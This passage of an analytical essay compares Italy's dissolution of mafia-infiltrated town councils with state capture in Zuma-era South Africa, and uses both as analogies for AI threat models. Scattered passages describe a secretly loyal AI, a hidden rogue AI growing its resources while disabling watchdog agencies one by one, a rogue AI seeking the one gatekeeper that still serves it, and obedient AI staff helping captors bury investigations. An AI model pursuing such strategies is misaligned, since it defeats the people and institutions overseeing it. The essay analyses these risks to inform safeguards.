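4. The president signs a decree that removes the mayor, the mayor's executive and the whole council.
5. Commissioners, usually three experienced civil servants from elsewhere, run the town for up to about two years, until residents elect a new council.

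In June 2026, for example, the cabinet dissolved the council of Francofonte, in Sicily, and put the town under commissioners for 18 months (Catania, 2026, *Sciolto il Comune di Francofonte*).

To dissolve a council, the government needs "concrete, unambiguous and relevant" evidence of direct or indirect links to organised crime, but it does not have to prove that anyone committed a crime. The courts treat dissolution as prevention rather than punishment, so they ask whether infiltration is probable, given all the circumstances. The government can also dissolve a council because its members gave in to pressure or failed to supervise their staff. Avviso Pubblico notes that the Constitutional Court upheld the law in 1993 as a last-resort measure for keeping public administration working.

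The commissioners can undo some of what the clan gained. They typically freeze new projects, review existing contracts, and revoke any contracts, permits or licences that firms seem to have obtained illegally or through mafia connections. They also train staff and hire temporary workers.

By 30 September 2026, governments had used the law 412 times, about once a month, against 292 councils and six public health authorities, according to Il Bo Live. According to Italy's interior ministry, 33 commissions were running towns in 2023.

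Maciocchi reports that the authorities closed 59 cases between 2010 and September 2025 without dissolving the council they had inspected. Courts had annulled 24 dissolutions by then, just under 6% of the total, mainly because the government had not produced concrete evidence of mafia links. This low rate does not prove that the other dissolutions were justified, because judges ask only whether infiltration was probable.

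### What happened to the towns

The best evidence on the effects of dissolving councils comes from *Organized Crime and Economic Growth* (Fenizia and Saggio, 2023), which studied 245 dissolutions between 1991 and 2016. For 211 of them, it found a town in another region that had never had a mafia-related dissolution and was similar in population, employment, earnings and mix of industries. It then compared how the two groups of towns changed.

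Employment had followed the same path in both groups before the dissolutions. Nine years afterwards, the towns that had lost their councils had gained, relative to the others:

| Outcome | Difference after nine years |
|---|---|
| Private-sector employment | +16.9% |
| Number of firms | +9.4% |
| Industrial property prices | +15% |
| Average wages | −4.6% |
| House prices | No clear change |

Wages fell mainly because many of the new workers started in low-paid jobs. The property prices are evidence of real growth because buyers pay more for factories only if they expect to use them, whereas employment figures could rise if people merely moved from undeclared to declared work.

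Most of the growth began in the third year, around the time residents elected a new council. The number of firms rose by almost 20% in sectors where the mafia is common, such as construction and waste disposal, and did not noticeably change in other sectors. Firms that had won council contracts before the dissolution tended to lose staff, though that estimate is imprecise. This suggests that the clans had been keeping competitors out.

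Fenizia and Saggio also looked at councils that the government dissolved for reasons unrelated to the mafia. Commissioners took over there too, but the gains were much smaller. Fenizia and Saggio estimate that putting experienced administrators in charge explains only about 20% of the effect of a mafia-related dissolution.

Comparisons between matched towns in the same region showed smaller and less certain gains, perhaps because neighbouring towns had benefited too. The police investigations that lead to dissolutions can also lead to arrests, so it is hard to separate the effect of removing a council from that of jailing the gangsters behind it.

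Daniele and Geys tested whether removing the clans also improves the quality of local politicians, measured by years of schooling. They followed more than 1,500 southern towns from 1985 to 2011. Before a council was dissolved over mafia infiltration, its politicians had three to four months less schooling than they would otherwise have had. The gap was about a year for mayors and members of their executives, who have the most power over contracts. It was small and uncertain for ordinary councillors. Dissolutions for other reasons had no significant effect, so a fresh election alone does not explain the improvement.

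These results fit the model of bribes and threats, but schooling is a rough measure of ability and an even worse measure of honesty. A clan could find an educated politician, such as a lawyer, more useful than one with little schooling.

Their data also give weak evidence of how long infiltration goes undetected. Across all local politicians, the gap in schooling appeared about six years before dissolution and became statistically clear only in the last three. Infiltration may therefore last several years before the state acts, although the gap among mayors and their executives was fairly constant throughout.

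### Whether the clans come back

Governments have dissolved 298 bodies, 86 of them more than once. They have dissolved Marano di Napoli's council five times. In Castellammare di Stabia, commissioners took over in February 2022 and residents elected a new council in June 2024. The president dissolved that council too in the summer of 2026 (Valle, 2026, *Castellammare. Scioglimento, il decreto di Mattarella*).

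The 29% repeat rate may understate how often clans return, because some recaptured councils go undetected and others have only recently held elections. It could also be too high, because prefects may watch a town more closely after one dissolution.

In *Una politica antimafia che funziona?*, the sociologist Vittorio Mete (2025) reports that 374 councils had held elections after a dissolution, and that voters immediately re-elected 31 of the removed mayors. Another 29 won council seats and two received posts in the new executive, so about one removed mayor in six returned to local government straight away.

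Researchers disagree about what it means when old politicians return to office. Fenizia and Saggio treat it as a sign that the mafia still has influence, and they found no significant economic gains in the towns where fewer newcomers won. Mete thinks re-electing a removed mayor can be a form of civil disobedience by voters who resent the state's intervention and are not under a clan's control. Both could be right about different towns. But if Mete is right about many of the towns with fewer newcomers, their lack of significant gains is weaker evidence that the clans survived.

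Mete calls dissolution a stopgap. Commissioners have no more power than an ordinary mayor and council. They leave within about two years, and he thinks a mayor needs about ten to make a visible difference. Commissioners can put the accounts in order but can do little about the local economy or the way politicians win votes.

They may also leave the clan's contacts in place. In Torre Annunziata, earlier inspectors had described an employee of the council's waste company as a link between the administration and the Camorra. He still had his job when the president dissolved the council for the third time, in June 2026, even though he was facing a new trial.

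When clans keep coming back, the detection lag greatly affects how much of the time they control the council. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clan regains control four years after each dissolution and the authorities take another six years to remove it. The clan then controls the council 60% of the time. If the authorities needed only three years, that share would fall to 43%. Keeping the clan out for eight years instead of four would have the same effect.

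### Who can remove an elected council

Dissolution works only if the people who order it are not under the clan's control. A town councillor in Calabria may fear the local boss, but the prefect can call on national police and the commissioners can go home afterwards. If a criminal group also controlled the interior ministry, the prefect's report would go to people allied with the group. No higher Italian authority could then dissolve the ministry, which is why capture of a national government, as in South Africa, is harder to reverse.

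Even an honest government may not want to act against an infiltrated council. A criminal investigation in Rome raised the possibility of an inspection there. According to Mete, Prime Minister Matteo Renzi objected, before seeing the evidence, that Italy should not tell the world it was mafia-ridden, and the matter ended there. Maciocchi reports that the governments of Mario Monti and Paolo Gentiloni dissolved the most councils for their time in office. Both had support from across the parties, which may have made unpopular decisions easier. However, Fenizia and Saggio cite an earlier study by Mete which found that governments were no more likely to dissolve councils run by their opponents.

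If the town and the interior ministry both used the same secretly loyal AI, it could make the ministry less independent. Commissioners who replaced the councillors but kept the software would repeat the mistake made with the waste company's employee. An allied AI, by contrast, would start working for the commissioners on their first day, while some human staff might resist them.

The strongest objection to the law is that it cancels an election on evidence too weak to convict anyone. The legal article *Participation as a Barrier to "More Likely Than Not"* questions whether measures based on such wide official discretion restrict private interests too severely. Critics also object that neither the councillors nor the voters take part in the decision. The councillors can go to court afterwards, but by then the commissioners are running the town.

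People the state holds responsible can also lose the right to stand for office, now for up to ten years. Courts issued 161 first-instance rulings on these bans between 2011 and 2023. The bans make it harder for a clan's politicians to return to office, but they can also end the political career of someone no criminal court has convicted.

Many residents do not see why their council has to be dissolved, and Mete writes that they ask where the arrests are. A captured council and the commissioners who replace it both have legal authority, but the council may also have legitimacy because people voted for it. In San Luca, in Calabria, residents eventually stopped putting up candidates and let the commissioners run the town.

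Albertini and Ghisletta found that dissolutions for mafia infiltration also reduced turnout in national, regional and provincial elections, where the town council was not at stake. Turnout fell by about two percentage points and stayed lower for at least six years. Dissolutions for other reasons had no such effect. The researchers think that news of the infiltration makes people trust politics less. Fenizia and Saggio, by contrast, attribute the economic growth partly to greater trust in local institutions. Business owners may feel safer investing in a town even as its voters become more cynical about politicians.

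Musco (2026), in *Comuni sciolti per mafia, cosa cambia con la riforma in Calabria*, argues that dissolution decrees sometimes show inefficiency and disorder but no concrete proof of mafia influence, and that suitable support could fix those problems. In November 2026 the cabinet approved a bill to reform the local government code, which parliament has not yet passed. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Nella riforma degli enti locali c’è il tutor per i Comuni*, the reform would provide a "tutor" for councils at risk of infiltration and strengthen the duty to rotate staff in dissolved ones. A tutor could help a badly run but honest town keep its elected council, but could also give a clan that already controlled a town time to hide the evidence.

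## State capture in South Africa

The Italian government can dissolve a town council that the Mafia controls, but South Africa had no higher authority that could dissolve its national government. A judicial inquiry found that Jacob Zuma, president from 2009 to 2018, had helped the Guptas, a business family, gain control of large state companies. Zuma and the Guptas deny wrongdoing.

### Buying the rules

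In *Seize the state, seize the day* (2000), Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann used the term "state capture" to describe how firms in former Soviet bloc countries had shaped the rules to their own advantage. They distinguished it from administrative corruption, in which a firm pays officials to apply a rule differently. Bribing a customs officer to overlook a tariff is administrative corruption, while bribing members of parliament to abolish the tariff is state capture. The size of the bribe and the rank of the person who takes it don't affect the distinction.

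*State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's submission to the South African inquiry, describes how researchers measured capture in 1999 by surveying nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. The researchers asked managers whether private payments to public officials had directly and significantly affected their business. The question covered decisions by parliaments, governments, courts, central banks and political parties. Countries where more firms said yes were rated as more captured. Azerbaijan scored 41% and Hungary 7%.

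In the most captured countries, firms that paid for influence grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were over five times as likely to say their property had become more secure. But overall, firms in those countries grew less than half as fast as firms elsewhere. The firms that paid got the protection a state normally offers everyone, while their competitors got less of it.

The survey could record only what managers noticed and were willing to admit. Uzbekistan had the lowest score, 6%, probably because its dictatorship was hard for firms to buy or because managers were afraid to answer.

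The original idea also assumed that the captors were outside the state. Many scholars now include political leaders and parties among them, according to R4D's *State Capture Matters*. This wider definition fits South Africa, where the president took part. The Guptas also gained less from new laws than from the appointment of friendly officials. Dávid-Barrett defines state capture as narrow interest groups taking control of the institutions that make public policy, which fits South Africa better than the original idea does.

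### Appointments and contracts

Raymond Zondo, then the deputy chief justice, led the inquiry. His commission heard more than 300 witnesses and published its findings in 2022. It described a series of appointments and dismissals that began soon after Zuma took office.

| Date | Institution | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Prosecuting authority | Zuma appoints Menzi Simelane as its head. The Constitutional Court annuls the appointment in 2012 |
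| Late 2010 to early 2011 | Transnet, the freight and ports company | Zuma dismisses the minister who had resisted his choice of chief executive. Her successor appoints a new board and Brian Molefe |
| 2011 | Intelligence services | Three chiefs want to investigate the Guptas, meet resistance from their minister and soon leave |
| September 2014 | Tax service | Zuma appoints Tom Moyane, who breaks up specialist investigation units |
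| December 2014 | The Hawks, a police unit for serious corruption | The police minister suspends its head |
| December 2014 to April 2015 | Eskom, the electricity company | A new board suspends four executives, and Molefe arrives from Transnet |
| December 2015 | National Treasury | Zuma dismisses the finance minister, but gives up his chosen replacement after four days |

In March 2014 the state-owned company Transnet agreed to buy 1,064 locomotives for about R54 billion, and the commission traced kickbacks from a Chinese supplier to companies linked to the Guptas. Eskom, also state-owned, later paid a Gupta company in advance for coal, which helped the Gupta company buy the Optimum mine.

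The commission estimated that state capture had tainted about R57 billion of public spending, more than 97% of it by Transnet and Eskom. The Guptas' network received at least R15 billion. Some of the R57 billion bought locomotives and coal that the country could use, so the figure does not measure what the country lost.

Most of the former ministers and executives the commission criticised have also denied wrongdoing. A commission of inquiry can make findings and recommend charges, but it cannot convict anyone.

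### Why the order mattered

People who steal public money have longer to use it if they first gain influence over the agencies that would investigate them. By the time Eskom was helping the Guptas to buy a coal mine, new people ran the Hawks and the tax service, and the intelligence chiefs who had wanted to investigate the family had left long before. The commission thought that an investigation in 2011 might have prevented much of what followed.

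Suppose, using invented numbers, that four agencies watch a state company and each discovers serious fraud an average of 0.3 times a year. Together they would take an average of ten months to discover it. If three of them were disabled by appointing allies to run them, the remaining agency would take an average of 40 months. In the earlier model, a hidden AI that doubles its resources every three months would grow about tenfold in ten months and about 10,000-fold in 40. Disabling each agency would also make it safer for the AI to attack the next.

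The South African dates fit this logic only roughly. Molefe was running Transnet more than three years before Moyane joined the tax service. Zuma also had his own reason to want friendly prosecutors, since he had faced corruption charges over an arms deal until April 2009. Weakening the watchdogs could have helped the Guptas even if nobody did it for that purpose.

Some of the evidence was also public early on. In April 2013 a jet carrying guests to a Gupta wedding landed at an air force base near Pretoria, and newspapers covered it for weeks. A government investigation blamed officials. Newspaper readers could therefore know a great deal during the detection lag. A rogue AI that controlled the heads of a few agencies might not need to hide very carefully from anyone else.

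### What ended it

Thuli Madonsela, the Public Protector, whose office investigates government misconduct, published a report called *State of Capture* in November 2016. She had run out of time to complete the inquiry, so she ordered President Zuma to set up a commission. To prevent him from choosing his own investigator, she required him to appoint a judge picked by the chief justice. In March 2016, in a dispute over public money spent on Zuma's home, the Constitutional Court had ruled that her orders were binding unless a court set them aside. Zuma challenged the order to set up a commission, lost in December 2017 and appointed the commission the next month.

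Without the courts, her report would probably have been advice that the president could ignore. But neither she nor the judges could remove him.

Leaked emails made the accusations much harder to deny. From May 2017, journalists at amaBhungane, Daily Maverick and News24 published stories from a cache of more than 100,000 emails taken from a Gupta company's server. That August, opposition parties brought a motion of no confidence in Zuma. Parliament voted by secret ballot, so members of the governing African National Congress (ANC) could vote against him without being identified. He survived by 198 votes to 177.

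The immediate cause of Zuma's fall was a vote inside the ANC. In December 2017 Cyril Ramaphosa won the party leadership by 2,440 votes to 2,261 against Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, Zuma's former wife and preferred successor. Ramaphosa would have lost if 90 of his delegates had switched sides. The party then pressed Zuma to go, and he resigned on 14 February 2018.

The leadership vote probably had the most influence on when Zuma left. The reports and leaks may have moved some delegates, though others were bargaining over jobs and regional alliances. The Public Protector and the courts did more to determine what happened after he left, because the inquiry was already under way by then and did not depend on his successor's enthusiasm. If 90 delegates had switched sides, the vote would have gone the other way, so it would be rash to expect the same luck in another country.

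### How the banks closed the Guptas' accounts

Private companies had begun to act before any of this. Absa, one of South Africa's four biggest banks, told Gupta companies in December 2015 that it would close their accounts, and the other three had followed by April 2016. Engineering News' *ANC, ministers threatened Standard Bank to force it to keep Gupta accounts* links the closures to about 70 suspicious transactions, worth almost R7 billion, in the records of the Financial Intelligence Centre, the state's anti-money-laundering agency.

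A South African bank can normally end its contract with a customer by giving reasonable notice. It does not have to prove a crime or ask a court, as the police must to freeze an account. But closing an account is weaker than freezing it, because the bank has to return the customer's money.

The Guptas' holding company, Oakbay, asked the government, the presidency and the ANC to intervene. A public campaign named the banks' chief executives and accused them of threatening thousands of jobs, according to Engineering News' *Zwane issued ultimatum to bank on closing Gupta accounts, inquiry hears*. In private, Oakbay, the ANC and a committee of ministers each invited Standard Bank's chief executive to discuss the account closures.

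The cabinet had set up this committee in April 2016 under Mosebenzi Zwane, the minister of mineral resources, whose job had nothing to do with banking. Standard Bank met the committee in May. The bank's representative, Ian Sinton, later told the commission he had explained that the bank could not break the law. According to South Africa Today, Zwane replied that he would change the law to stop banks closing accounts.

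Nedbank was the last of the four to act, so the committee tried to keep it as the Guptas' main bank. Nedbank's chief executive, Mike Brown, testified that Zwane suggested that keeping the accounts open would save jobs. Zwane also complained that some banks had refused to meet him, and remarked that the government decided on banking licences. Brown took this as a veiled threat, as BusinessLIVE reported in *Mosebenzi Zwane pushed Nedbank to keep Gupta accounts open, Mike Brown says* (2018).

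The threat was weaker than it sounded because the Reserve Bank, whose independence the constitution protects, supervised banks and handled their licences. The finance minister, Pravin Gordhan, also refused to intervene and asked the High Court to confirm that he had no power to do so. In August 2017 the judges dismissed his application as unnecessary because the law was already clear.

In September 2016, almost a year before that ruling, Zwane announced that the cabinet wanted a judicial inquiry into the banks and had recommended considering a state bank, TechCentral reported. Zuma's office disowned the statement. The commission later found that Zwane had misrepresented the cabinet's decision, according to DispatchLIVE (2022). The commission also found that Zuma had wanted the committee to help his friends, and that this was improper interference between the banks and their customers, according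 to Mondaq.

The banks acted partly out of self-interest. A bank that handles suspicious money can face large fines, and foreign banks may refuse to process its dollar payments. Zondo's view was that the banks were obliged to act once the looting became notorious, and that three of them might have been asked why they took so long (Polity, 2022). According to the Mail & Guardian, the commission also criticised Nedbank over a separate deal with the state airports company, from which a Gupta-linked adviser extracted fees.

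The account closures did not stop the Gupta family quickly either. Gupta companies completed the purchase of the Optimum mine in April 2016, while the big banks were closing their accounts. They still had the Bank of Baroda, which belongs to the Indian state, and the family seems to have managed with that one willing bank for almost two years. In February 2018, when the bank was preparing to leave South Africa, several Gupta companies, including Optimum, sought protection from their creditors. Zuma was also falling from power that month, so losing their last bank was not their only problem.

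A rogue AI would have the same incentive to find the one gatekeeper that would still serve it. When the big banks turn a customer away, her business becomes slower and more expensive to run, but she loses access to the financial system only if every other bank turns her away too.

Zondo thought banks should have to hear from a customer before closing her accounts. Such a rule would have given the Guptas more time, but it would also protect people like the New Zealand woman whose bank closed all her accounts after she helped it return stolen money.

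### Who could refuse an order

The president could not dismiss judges or bank executives when they displeased him, and could remove the Public Protector only with parliament's support. Treasury officials and tax investigators had much less protection because they answered to people he had appointed, so resistance among them depended on individuals willing to lose their jobs.

Mcebisi Jonas, the deputy finance minister, said that in October 2015 one of the Gupta brothers offered him R600 million and promotion to finance minister, and that he refused. The family denies this. According to Corruption Watch's *Zondo commission final report* (2022), Zondo described the Treasury's escape from capture as a miracle. He spoke far less favourably of other institutions, where many people obeyed their new bosses.

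Now suppose that AI systems did the officials' work and obeyed whoever held the office above them.

| Check | What an obedient AI would change |
|---|---|
| Courts and the Public Protector | Little, as long as independent people still made the decisions |
| Banks | Little, because the AI would obey the bank and not the minister |
| The Treasury | A new minister would have a fully cooperative staff on the first morning |
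| Tax and police investigators | A new chief could end an investigation with one instruction |
| Leaks to journalists | The AI would not copy a server and take it to a newspaper |

Moyane had to reorganise the tax service to get rid of its investigation units, and experienced staff left and spoke out. If obedient AI had staffed the units, he could have kept them and told them what to ignore. An outsider would have seen the same organisation chart and the same number of open cases.

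The number of people involved also matters. If a minister needs 20 officials to help bury an investigation, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing or telling someone, the chance that all 20 go along with it is only about 12%. If 20 copies of one AI do the work instead, they will probably all comply or all refuse.

An AI that followed the law would refuse some orders, such as one to forge a tender. But much of the state capture in South Africa used powers that officials lawfully held. A minister may appoint a board, and a police chief may decide that a case is not worth pursuing. To refuse to carry out such decisions, an AI would have to conclude that the reasons behind them were improper, and a government might not want software that questions its motives.

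A more modest safeguard would be to have the AI notify an independent body, such as the courts or the auditor-general, whenever it is ordered to close a corruption case. It could then obey the order without keeping it secret. The president would have to capture that body too, which is harder if he cannot appoint its head alone.

### The state of repair in 2026

By November 2026 the government had recovered R17.2 billion linked to state capture, according to SAnews' *Government recovers R17.2 billion linked to state capture* (2026). That is about 30% of the spending the commission considered tainted, though the two figures measure different things. Of the 60 reforms Ramaphosa had promised, 34 were complete or nearly complete, 11 were on track, and 15 were neither.

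In October, Zondo disputed the government's assurances that it was fully implementing his recommendations, Mafisa (2026) reported in *'It is disappointing'*. One gap was that an independent agency against corruption in public procurement still did not exist in August, as Grange (2026) pointed out in *No procurement watchdog body yet, four years past State Capture report*. The Constitutional Court, whose judges had helped to restrain Zuma under the same constitution, then struck down the 2024 procurement law because parliament had not adopted it properly. The government now needs a new law.

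Prosecutions have been slow. SAnews counts six finished cases, all ending in convictions, and 15 still in court. In *Zondo exposed the corruption; now Madlanga is closing the net*, Cruywagen (2026) counted only three significant convictions by July that came directly from the commission's evidence. Many of the people the commission implicated have never been charged, and some still sit in parliament.

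In October a court convicted two directors and three companies over R107.5 million that should have been used to restore mined land at Optimum and another mine (Bega, 2026, *Gupta-linked mine executives convicted of over R107.5m rehabilitation funds*). The sum is about 0.2% of the tainted spending. The sentencing has been delayed until 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Gupta-linked R107m convicts must wait until 2027 for sentencing*).

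The Transnet case matters more because it involves more money. Molefe and two other former executives asked a court to strike it off the roll, arguing that it had not reached trial after four years there. They failed in November, according to *Molefe, Singh and Gama fail in bid to have Transnet corruption case* (Seeletsa, 2026). Police in Dubai arrested two of the Gupta brothers in 2022, but the United Arab Emirates refused to extradite them. South Africa was still trying to bring the family back in September 2026.

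The agencies that investigate corruption are still in trouble. Andy Mothibi, the head of the prosecuting authority, said that month that he was resetting its anti-corruption directorate (Njilo, 2026, *‘No one is immune’*). One of the directorate's senior prosecutors had testified that its former head sidelined experienced colleagues in a case against police intelligence officers (Mabasa, 2026, *Johnson sidelined senior prosecutors in Crime Intelligence arrests, commission hears*).

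He was speaking to another judicial commission, which has held hearings since September 2025 on the infiltration of law enforcement. Unlike Zondo's inquiry, it has led to arrests and dismissals while still sitting. But South Africa is still finding out which of its investigators it can trust, almost nine years after Zuma resigned.
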